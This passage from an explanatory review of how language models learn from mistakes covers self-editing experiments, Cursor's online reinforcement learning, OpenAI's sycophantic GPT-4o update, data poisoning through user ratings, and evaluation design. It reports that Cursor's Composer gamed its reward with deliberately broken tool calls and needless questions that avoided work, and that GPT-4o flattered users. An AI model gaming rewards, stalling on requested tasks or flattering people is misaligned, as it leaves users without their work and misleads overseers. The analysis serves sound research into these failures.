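Fan and colleagues also gave the task to versions of Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. The smallest made no edit, and most of its code failed to run. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights. Its own tests then showed that it could no longer solve any problems, and it withdrew the changes at the end of the session. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal the drop.

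The paper concludes that models gain the ability to rewrite themselves as they get larger. The largest model did run better experiments and respond to their results, but unequal test conditions weaken the comparison. Each smaller model completed only one session on its own weights, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Under those conditions, the largest model also failed to improve and decided to withdraw its edit. It succeeded only when answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, which made tests quicker and left time for more of them. No smaller model completed a session with that limit.

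In another experiment, the 27-billion-weight model had to repair a copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one table in the copy's layer 30 with strong random noise, and the copy could no longer solve any of the test problems. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. It found that the largest weight in that table was 1,397 times the typical size, and it capped the extreme values there and in 19 other tables.

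The copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the values in the faulty table would have raised it to 55.0%, so the other 19 changes lowered accuracy without the model detecting it. Although the model had tested the repair only on text, the repair also raised accuracy across six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

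This shows that a model can diagnose a fault inside a network with very little help. But the fault was obvious, since noise at less than a third of that strength had barely affected the model. The undamaged version also did all the reasoning, whereas a model with flawed reasoning would have to use that same reasoning to find the flaw.

Of the methods in this section, self-editing drew most directly on the model's own failures, because it began with a set of graded answers. But the failure was a general one that recurred hundreds of times. All 490 test problems were mathematical, so we can't tell from the gain whether the edits harmed the model's other abilities, such as writing.

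### One company's bug

Directly editing the assistant's weights would be a poor response to the payment bug, because the assistant only lacked a fact about two of the company's programs and no part of its network was broken.

A model trained with SEAL could write out implications of the note about time zones, such as that the invoicing software might have the same fault, and train on them. But in Zweiger and colleagues' experiment, each update made the model forget some of what it had learned from earlier ones, and a busy assistant might add several notes a day. A memory layer might store the facts about the two programs with less interference. SDFT could use the successful fix as its example, and would have the best chance of changing how the assistant approaches similar bugs.

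The company would also need its own copy of the weights, or its own adapter or memory table. Lessons about its time zones are useless to the model's other customers, and the company may not want them to know how its payment software works.

Another difficulty is that the company may lack the reliable passages, correct examples or graded answers that people supplied in the experiments. Its only evidence might be that the tests passed. If the assistant had changed two things at once and credited the wrong one, SEAL would write implications of that false explanation, and SDFT would teach the student to agree with it.

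## Learning from users in a live product

A company that uses a coding assistant may have only a passed test to show that a repair was right. The assistant's provider has far more evidence, because it can see how thousands or millions of people respond to the model's work. They keep a suggestion or delete it, or they ask again in different words. A provider can turn these responses into new weights in six steps:

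1. The product logs each request, the model's answer and what the user did next.
2. Software infers which answers succeeded.
3. The provider chooses which logs to train on.
4. A training program produces a candidate model.
5. The provider tests the candidate for regressions, which are tasks that the current model gets right and the candidate gets wrong.
6. If the candidate passes, the provider releases it, often to a small share of users first.

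Most users don't grade the answers they get, so it is difficult to infer whether an answer succeeded. *WildFeedback* (2024) describes a method that looks for signs of satisfaction or annoyance in ordinary conversations and has GPT-4 summarise what the user seems to want. In one version, GPT-4 then writes a better answer, and the model trains on the pair, with the answer that annoyed the user as the bad example.

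### Periodic updates and constant change

Most providers run this loop centrally and at intervals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. GitHub has also released several major versions of the model that suggests edits in its Copilot programming assistant.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the AI governance research group Oxford AIGI, contrasts central updates with a model whose weights change while people are using it. Suppose a model says Australia's capital is Sydney, and a user corrects it to Canberra. With central updates, the correction joins a large batch, and a later version may give everyone the right answer. A model that changed after every conversation might get it right for the next user a minute later.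 But if the first user had insisted on Melbourne, the model could spread that error just as quickly, before anyone had tested the change.

### Cursor's fast loop

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has published accounts of a central loop that runs several times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

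$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and possible edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor's training method needs data on how users respond to suggestions from the current version of the model, so the company has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

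The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790. Most of the gain therefore came from withholding suggestions that users didn't want, which in this example cut rejections by 30%.

Composer, another Cursor model, carries out larger programming tasks. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments, but a user is much harder to simulate than a computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on real use instead. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs regression tests. It can release an improved version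 as often as every five hours. Each version is still a fixed model that has passed these tests, so rejecting an edit doesn't change the model a programmer is using at that moment.

In a comparison with live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor measured its own product and gave no sample sizes or margins of error. An edit can also stay in the code because nobody has noticed its flaws. Cursor usually receives a response within an hour, but a bad repair to payment software might go unnoticed until the end of the month.

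Composer also found ways to collect reward without doing the work. The model reads files and runs commands by writing requests called tool calls. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by writing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer then learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

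Both tricks resemble the Tab model's option to suggest nothing, which its designers gave a reward of zero because an unwanted suggestion distracts the user. But Composer's users have asked it to do a task, and a needless question leaves that task undone. With tricks like these, a model can make fewer mistakes by attempting less.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to finish their work. This is plausible for a broken tool call, which users and engineers can both see, but less convincing when users like the bad behaviour.

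### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on the company's community forum, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

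Changing the balance of rewards can have this effect. Suppose an honest but unwelcome answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.3 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% of the reward and approval for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.50. If correctness counts for only 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.58. Training then pushes the model towards the worse answer, even though users haven't changed their opinion of either one.

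Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were weak evidence of quality, because the user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had served as a reward in training.

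OpenAI first reduced the harm by changing the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version over about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements look good. The company could recover quickly because it still had a single earlier model to go back to.

### Diagnosing failures before retraining

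A provider can also examine each failure before deciding whether to train on it. In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) at the company Fastino Labs automated this work for small models that do one job. In their system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads logs in which a person or program has already marked the failures and supplied corrections. It sorts the failures by cause and tests the deployed model with new examples to confirm each weakness. It then builds a training set from corrected failures, similar-looking cases with different answers and, if the model was fine-tuned before, some of the data used then.

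Training restarts from the original base model each time, so the provider can undo a bad lesson by going back to the previous training set. By default, the system accepts a new model only if it fixes at least 96% of the failures and breaks no more than two in a sample of answers that were right before.

In one trial, a small model sorted 2,999 requests into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. For example, it put many questions about flight times under "time", because both kinds of question often begin with "how long". After retraining on 1,254 examples, it corrected 450 of the 453 errors and kept 197 of 198 previously correct answers. The process took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48. When Claude added 17 examples to fix the remaining errors, the score fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, and the system restored the earlier version.

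The paper describes this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure is the share of all requests the model got right, and the second is the share of old failures it fixed. The training set included corrected versions of those failures, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle new requests. At the rate of one error in the sample of 198, the update would have broken about 13 of the 2,546 answers that had been right, but a single error is too little evidence to estimate that rate precisely. The requests came from a public test collection, not from real customers.

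Another experiment tested the effect of bad lessons in the logs. For example, a maths problem might be changed to say that someone "didn't buy" an item, while the supplied answer still assumed the purchase. The share of such logs rose from 15% to 40% over three rounds. On school maths, the score of a model trained on everything fell from 71.6% to 64.7%, while that of the model Claude managed rose from 75.9% to 81.2%. The managed model's score could not fall between rounds because the system discarded any update that lowered it.

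Over the three rounds, indiscriminate retraining lowered scores on six of the seven tasks, by at most 6.9 points, and raised the score on the other. According to the paper's summary, it "degrades by up to 43 points", but 43 points is the final gap between the two methods on a trivia task. They were already 39.5 points apart on that task before the first bad logs arrived, and the indiscriminate method lost only 0.9 points on it.

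In a more controlled comparison, every method trained on correct answers, even for the corrupted questions. Accuracy was 64.4% after training on everything, 71.2% after training on only the clean data, and 72.2% after training on the examples Claude selected. Claude's selection beat the clean data by about six questions out of 572. So nearly all the benefit came from keeping bad examples out, which a provider might achieve with a simpler filter.

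### One set of weights for many people

A lesson that helps one customer can harm another. For example, one company may store dates in local time and another in universal time, and a shared model can't default to both. Stored notes avoid this conflict, and a separate adapter for each person can too. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) introduces DITTO, a method that trains an adapter on a handful of examples of one user's preferred work. DITTO harmed some general abilities, but switching the adapter off for unrelated requests removed the damage.

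*UPSHIFT* (2026) leaves the weights alone and represents each user's recurring corrections as a single vector. While the model writes, the software adds that vector to its internal state:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,v_u$$

Here *h* is the model's internal vector, *v*<sub>u</sub> is the vector for user *u*, and *α* sets its strength. This could capture a preference for short answers, but a single fixed-size vector is unlikely to hold the details of a company's software.

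Shared training also puts private information at risk. Language models can memorise parts of their training text, so a model updated on one company's code might write an internal name or a password in a stranger's editor. A provider can remove obvious secrets, let customers opt out, or keep what the model learns from each customer in a separate adapter. It can also use differential privacy, which limits how far one user's data can move the weights and adds random noise to the update. This makes it hard to tell whether a particular person's data was in the training set. For the same reason, the model can hardly learn anything that only one user knows, such as which of that user's programs use different time zones.

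Some users may deliberately teach a model false information. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in simulations with small models that one ordinary user's dishonest ratings could plant false claims in a shared model without damaging its general abilities, so a broad regression test could miss them. Providers can limit each account's influence, wait for unconnected users to report the same error, and check factual corrections against trusted sources. These precautions also delay honest corrections, because the first person to report a real error has to wait for others to confirm it.

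### Safety tests that expire

Every update also weakens the evidence from earlier safety tests, because a model's refusals depend on the same weights that training adjusts. Oxford AIGI gives the example of a coding model that refuses a request, and the user then says they are a security professional. Most such users may be telling the truth, but if training rewards user satisfaction, the model could gradually become more willing to comply with everyone, including those who are lying.

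At one release every five hours, a provider would produce 67 versions during a two-week safety examination. Automated tests can keep up with that pace, but experts who probe a model by hand can't. Oxford AIGI suggests four responses:

- Set a limit on how far a model may drift from the tested version, and test it again when it passes that limit.
- Keep detailed records of what the model learned from use.
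- Separate the parts that produce safe behaviour from the parts that keep learning.
- Replace one-time approval with continuous monitoring.

None of these is fully developed. A drift limit would have to measure behaviour as well as weights, since GPT-6 Astra greatly changed a small model's maths scores by altering only 0.016% of that model's weights. Keeping the safety-related parts separate is difficult when many abilities share the same weights. If the model learns from the constant tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* argues that evaluators should follow how a system's behaviour develops over many sessions, because a test at release can't show how it will change later.

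### Whether anyone offers individual weights

As of December 2026, no major provider appears to offer each customer a model whose weights change continuously with that customer's use. Cursor updates one shared model, and in March it was only exploring versions for particular organisations. Google's customers can train their own adapters, but someone has to start each training run. Pioneer Agent can keep improving a separate small model for one task, but it does so in distinct runs that depend on marked failures.

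Giving each customer separate weights would keep one customer's lessons from reaching another, but a provider with 10,000 business customers would then have 10,000 changing models to test and, when something went wrong, restore. Each model would also have much less data to learn from. Jackson and colleagues report that user responses are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress, and Cursor uses billions of tokens for each update. A company with a few dozen programmers might take months to produce that much, and by then some of its early corrections would be out of date.

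## How to test whether a system has learned from its mistakes

A lesson needs to be tested whether it is stored in notes, an adapter or a shared model. A right answer the next day is weak evidence that the system has learned. If a model gets each question right half the time, and a tester retests it on the questions it just failed, it will get about half of them right without having learned anything.

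### An experiment for one mistake

Each condition in the working definition of learning from a mistake can become a measurement. For the coding assistant and the time-zone bug, the experiment would have five steps:

1. **Record the error.** Run the assistant on the bug many times from a clean start, count the failures, and save the faulty code so that it can face exactly the same task later.
2. **Give feedback.** A programmer explains that the two programs use different time zones.
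3. **Clear the session.** Delete the conversation and keep only what the system itself has stored, in notes or in weights.
4. **Wait.** Let the assistant do other work.
5. **Test again.** Run each kind of case in the table several times.

| Case | Example | Sign of a failed lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Same | The original payment bug | The assistant tries the same wrong explanations |
| Reworded | A customer complains that a payment "arrived yesterday" | It recognises only the original description |
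| Related | The invoicing software has the same fault | It learned a fix for one program |
| Look-alike | Dates are a day off because of a rounding error | It blames time zones anyway |
| Unrelated | Other programming tasks | It has become worse at them |

The wait before the retest should include the things that can make a system lose a lesson in practice, such as further lessons, summaries of old notes and new training. An idle week would test very little, because a stored note doesn't fade with time.

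A test that covers only the lesson can be badly misleading, because the training may have damaged other knowledge. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B a set of 100 deliberately false facts, such as that the United Kingdom is in Oceania. After training on these alone, the model correctly answered 76% of new questions whose answers followed from the changes, but its accuracy on questions that the changes should not have affected fell from 54% to 10%. When the training also included questions about unchanged facts, the model scored 77% on the first group and 52% on the second.

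### A control without the feedback

The experiment also needs a control, which is a second copy of the system that gets the same number of attempts and the same computation but no informative feedback. Suppose both copies fail 80 of 100 runs at the start, and later the copy with feedback fails 30 and the control fails 60. The error rate fell by 50 points with feedback and by 20 without it, so the feedback accounts for 30 points of the improvement. With only 10 runs each, a difference of 3 failures against 6 could easily be due to chance.

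Extra attempts alone can produce large gains. In *Hippo* (2026), an agent without a memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts at tasks on four websites but solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. *Hippo* concludes that a method for self-improvement has to beat plain retries under the same feedback and criterion for success.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) compares learning from failures with retrying. Its agent trains a small adapter after each failure and loads it again for similar tasks. On 165 research questions from the GAIA test, the agent's success rate rose from 38.8% to 55.8%. Giving the unchanged agent three attempts at each question, and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the rate by 10.9 points, so the adapters added about 6 points beyond retrying. The comparison counts attempts but not the computation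 used to write lessons and train adapters. The paper's evidence on related errors is stronger, because adapters trained only on easier GAIA questions raised success on harder, unseen ones by 10.5 points.

Removing feedback completely can be difficult. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra practise eight robot tasks for 20 episodes each. Over the last five episodes, its average score was 71.2 without notes from earlier attempts, 90.0 with notes but no official results, and 98.0 with both. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the official results, probably because Astra could often see what had gone wrong. The effect of the official results varied widely between tasks. With them, the success rate rose from 25% to 65% at installing a gear but fell from 60% to 30% at tightening a nut.

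A placebo can show whether the content of the feedback matters. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. In one condition, the researchers put a different failed call, with its own error message, into the transcript. This removed most of the tendency, so the models were repeating the call largely because its exact text was in the transcript. In the time-zone experiment, the control could receive a correction of similar length for a different bug.

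### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

A system that learns as it goes can store the effects of early luck in its notes, so its results vary more between runs than those of a fixed system. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested web-browsing agents with two kinds of written memory, running each experiment three times. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between runs with memory than without it. On one group of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and by 7.8 points with a memory method called ReasoningBank.

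The order of the tasks mattered even more. ReasoningBank raised the average success rate by 1.5 points in the usual order, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, but lowered it by 4.5 points in shuffled orders. The usual order starts with easier tasks, which creates a hidden curriculum that real users' requests don't follow. Some of the notes also recommended using programming interfaces, although the agent could only use a browser. Better information about the environment and the tasks recovered only 31% of the loss.

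A common test of reliability can be unfair to a system that learns, because it counts a task only if the agent solves it in every run. In the banking experiment, an agent that failed a task once and then solved it three times would score zero for that task, even though this is the pattern we would expect from learning. Tablan and colleagues therefore also measured how often the agent kept solving a task once it had learned it.

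### Scores by stage

A table of scores can follow many lessons at once. The tester measures every task before any training and again after each stage of training. In this invented example, the system trains on task 1 and then on task 2:

| When tested | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 40 | 30 |
| After training on task 1 | 70 | 38 |
| After training on task 2 | 62 | 75 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later training on an earlier task. The system scored 70 on task 1 after training on it and 62 after training on task 2, so backward transfer is −8. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier training on a task the system hasn't trained on yet. The system's score on task 2 rose from 30 to 38 before it trained on that task, so forward transfer is +8.

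With *n* tasks, the tester averages these differences. If *s*<sub>i,j</sub> is the score on task *j* after stage *i*, and stage 0 is the untrained system, then backward transfer *B* and forward transfer *F* are

$$B = \frac{(s_{n,1} - s_{1,1}) + \dots + (s_{n,n-1} - s_{n-1,n-1})}{n-1}$$

$$F = \frac{(s_{1,2} - s_{0,2}) + \dots + (s_{n-1,n} - s_{0,n})}{n-1}$$

To test whether a system learns from its mistakes, a tester could treat each week's corrections as one stage. Backward transfer would then measure whether the system retains old corrections, and forward transfer whether those corrections help with errors that nobody has corrected yet. But a system that never changes scores zero on both measures, which would look better than the −8 in the example. The tester therefore also has to report how much training on each task improved the system's performance on that task.

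### Eight methods and four kinds of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) used this kind of table to compare eight methods, most of the time on a single model, Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning switched off. The methods fall into four families:

- **Written instructions.** GEPA rewrites a prompt, and ACE adds entries to a playbook.
- **Training on examples.** SFT is ordinary fine-tuning, and SDFT is a form of self-distillation.
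- **Reinforcement learning.** GRPO favours answers that score above the average of their group, and SDPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers.
- **Compressed context.** Cartridges condenses a body of text into a small trained cache, and In-place TTT temporarily adjusts some weights as it reads an input.

The researchers then varied how the world changed between stages:

| Change | Test | Better results | Worse results |
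|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Tool use, then finance, then biology | SDFT, SDPO | GEPA, ACE |
| Changed facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | GRPO | SDFT, SDPO |
| Noisy trends | Predicting share prices from company filings, 2015–2020 | SDFT, Cartridges | GEPA, ACE, GRPO |
| Effects of its own actions | Linked steps in web apps such as Gmail | ACE and SFT, the only two tested | – |

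On the three subjects, GEPA improved by almost 40% during the finance stage and lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above those of the untrained model. The scoring may exaggerate forgetting, because each subject required its own answer format, and a correct finance answer written in the biology format would be marked wrong.

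When a fact changes, the model has to do the opposite and give up its old answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.24 in the last month, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO did well on changed facts without a similar drop on unchanged facts.

Most of this trade-off disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data. Many of the supposed changes were only new formatting or reordered lists, and the original scoring gave no credit for nearly correct answers. In the cleaned test, SDFT's score on unchanged facts stayed level, but neither SDFT nor SFT learned the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on the last month's changes, where SDPO had started at 0.17. The paper's summary still presents the trade-off as a main finding, although the cleaned test gives it little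 support.

The company filings were hard for a different reason. The model had to predict whether a share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after a filing, and even a sensible prediction often turns out wrong. GRPO can then reward bad reasoning that happens to give the right answer. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from near 50% to about 62%. The 62% figure seems to rest on only about 50 filings, and random guessing would do that well about 6% of the time.

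In the web apps, each step depended on the one before, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it. ACE raised the score of a larger model, with 32 billion weights, from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains. The researchers built its playbook from 25 to 30 chains and describe no separate test set, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same chains again. SFT raised Qwen3-8B's score from zero to 40.0% on three-step chains, but only to 6.7% on ten-step chains. SFT trained the model on the successes of stronger models, so these gains don't show that it learned from its own mistakes.

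No method did best on every test because the tests require conflicting behaviour. Keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour protects old skills and averages out noise, but it also preserves outdated facts. A method can replace those facts quickly if it fits the latest examples closely, but then it will also fit noise. A deployed system would encounter all four kinds of change and would have to work out which was which.

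The comparison is weaker evidence for ranking the methods. As the researchers acknowledge, it rests mainly on one small model. They also had to adapt the methods to a series of stages. In the original SDFT, the teacher is given an expert's answer. Here the teacher was the model from the previous stage, without such an answer, so the adaptation may have caused the poor results on changed facts. The methods that changed the weights made only about 16 updates per stage. Cartridges and In-place TTT also received material from earlier stages again, whereas GEPA and ACE did not.

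### Events that haven't happened

Tests that use real news are also weak because a newer model may have read about the event in pre-training, so a right answer after a lesson would not show that it learned from the lesson. Deliberately false facts avoid this problem but contradict much of what a model knows. For example, if a model is taught that the United Kingdom is in Oceania, it is unclear whether it should still say that England can play in the European football championship.

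Zheng and colleagues built a test called ParallelEvents from plausible events set between 2030 and 2035. One is Typhoon Kael, which strikes Japan with winds of 130 knots. The researchers and their software made up the typhoon, so no earlier document could have described it. The 41 groups of events also include a World Cup and an election. Human reviewers checked the events for consistency, so that no two disasters share a time and place, and corrected about 35% of the people, places and other entities.

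The invented facts in ParallelEvents rarely conflict with older ones. Only 0.39% of its paired names appear together on 1,000 or more Wikipedia pages, compared with 38.43% in an older test that uses false facts. Later models may train on the events once the researchers publish them, but the researchers can change the dates and details to make a new version. A tester should still question the model before teaching it the events, because it could guess a plausible result.

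The same paper introduces Synapse, a method for putting such facts into a model's weights. GPT-4.1 writes news articles about the events, and the model learns to predict their text. It then trains on pairs of answers in which a correct answer is preferred to one that is outdated, invented or needlessly evasive. Other pairs train it to decline questions it cannot answer, and general training data helps preserve its other abilities.

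The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B after it received 542 facts. The alternative, IKE, leaves the weights unchanged and puts 32 retrieved facts into the context.

| Method | One fact | Several linked facts | Consequences of an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 95.5% | 44.0% | 41.4% |
| Synapse | 87.5% | 44.2% | 84.3% |
| Synapse with 10 retrieved facts | 98.5% | 54.8% | 76.9% |

Synapse scored 73.7% over all the questions, and IKE scored 64.2%. Zheng and colleagues credit Synapse with better reasoning about new events, but without retrieval it was no better than IKE at combining linked facts. Its whole lead came from questions about consequences. Some of that lead may reflect a greater willingness to answer, because methods that relied on the context declined to answer 44% of these questions, and an answer could count as correct if it named one relevant cause and the right trend.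 Synapse was worse at exact numbers such as wind speeds, but retrieval corrected this.

The side effects differed between models. Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 44.5% to 43.8%, and the model became slightly better at declining unanswerable questions. Olmo 3 7B declined 77% of those questions before the training and 66% afterwards.

ParallelEvents is a good test of whether a model can absorb new facts, but Synapse received those facts in advance and didn't learn them from errors. Correcting an established belief may be harder than absorbing a new fact. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) notes that next-token training favours facts that appear often over more recent ones. The Synapse experiments also delivered all the facts in one batch, with no contradictory reports. A tester could adapt the invented events by letting a system answer wrongly, correcting it, and asking about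 the same subject again after a hundred other corrections.

### Five standards of evidence

A claim that a system "learns from its mistakes" can rest on very different results. The standards below run from the easiest to the hardest:

| Standard | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Repair | Correct an answer within the same session |
| Retention | Avoid the same error in new sessions, after other work, more often than the control |
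| Generalisation | Make fewer related errors, without new errors on look-alike and unrelated cases |
| Accumulation | Keep early lessons through hundreds of later ones, in varied orders, and remain able to learn |
| Learning in use | Go on improving for months with feedback that is late, missing or sometimes wrong |

Models already repair many answers when they can check them, and the banking agents met the retention standard under favourable conditions. The adapters of Kansal and colleagues are partial evidence of generalisation, since they helped with harder questions and the paper reports no interference with existing abilities. There is little evidence of accumulation, since SDFT's best result in its original form covered three skills, and SEAL's performance on earlier lessons declined as it learned new ones.

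Cursor's frequent updates come closest to learning while in use, because they depend on noisy responses from real users. But the company's published comparison doesn't show whether particular lessons lasted, or how much the product would have improved without them.

A proper test would run two copies of a system side by side for several months and assign new requests to them at random. Only one copy would be allowed to keep what it learned. The testers would mix a known share of wrong corrections into the feedback and score the answers separately, using checks that neither copy could see. If the provider released a better base model during the test, both copies would have to switch to it on the same day. Otherwise the testers might mistake the provider's progress for the system's own learning.

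## Why language models state falsehoods and whether they must

Current language models often give confident answers when they lack the facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One real answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. A chatbot without that information could have said "I don't know".

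Some researchers use statistics or the theory of computation to argue that hallucinations like these are inevitable. Their arguments rely on assumptions that a finished chatbot doesn't have to meet.

### Judging statements and generating them

False statements in the training text cause some errors, but removing them all would not prevent every error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a lower limit on the error rate of a base model (one that has been pre-trained but not post-trained) that holds even when all its training text is true.

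The proof uses the language model as a classifier. The model gives every statement a probability, so it can sort statements into likely and unlikely ones. If this sorting doesn't separate true statements from false ones, the model will also generate false ones.

Let *V* be the set of valid statements on some subject and *E* the set of plausible errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| the number in each. In the judging test, half the statements come from the training text and are therefore valid, and half are random picks from *E*. The model "accepts" a statement if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/|*E*|. The share it misjudges is err<sub>iiv</sub>, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The probability that it generates an error is err, and the theorem connects the two:

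$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that those statements make up. The proof takes four steps:

1. **Accepted errors.** Each error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|*E*|). If the model accepts it, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as high. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>.
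2. **Rejected valid statements.** Suppose the valid statements that the model rejects make up a share *r* of the training text. That text supplies half the test, so they add *r*/2 to err<sub>iiv</sub>.
3. **What the model generates instead.** By the definition of *δ*, the model gives the statements it rejects a total probability of at least *r* − *δ*. Valid statements can account for only a little of this, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Errors must account for the rest, which is at least *r* − *δ* − |*V*|/|*E*|.
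4. **The total.** Adding the errors from steps 1 and 3 gives the formula.

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Pre-training tends to make *δ* small too. If the model gave its accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the training penalty, so training pushes *δ* towards zero. This is a weak form of calibration, which generally means that probabilities match actual frequencies.

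For example, a model that has never seen a person's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies half the test, and *δ* is zero because it accepts nothing. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, almost exactly the error rate of a random guess.

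### Birthdays that appear once

Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, so a model can easily learn it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthday questions concern people the model has never read about, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of a bird-watcher's first 100 sightings are species seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species the watcher hasn't yet seen.

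Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of new birthday questions of the same kind will be about people whose birthdays never appeared. If the model answers those questions, it can only guess, so a calibrated base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The errors don't have to involve the birthdays that appeared once, because the model could have memorised those.

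The "about" matters. The exact theorem also subtracts a term for the size of the sample, *N*:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of birthday statements that appear once, and |*E*| is the number of wrong dates for each person. The result holds with at least 99% probability. With *s* = 20% and *δ* = 0, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% for 100 million birthday statements and about 8% for a million. The formula guarantees no minimum for 10,000 statements. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to *s*, so the estimate is nearly exact with a large sample.

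This version of the theorem covers only facts with no pattern behind them. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from other examples, and the names of capital cities appear often in training text. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital probably had enough examples to learn from, but may have picked up a common misconception from that text.

Other errors occur because the model is badly suited to the task. A model that predicts each word from only the previous two can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because its input is "out of" in both cases. Averaged over the two sentences, it must be wrong at least half the time. A more modern model, DeepSeek-V3, was asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts. The reasoning model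 DeepSeek-R1 found the one D by using a better procedure, spelling out the letters.

### What the bound leaves out

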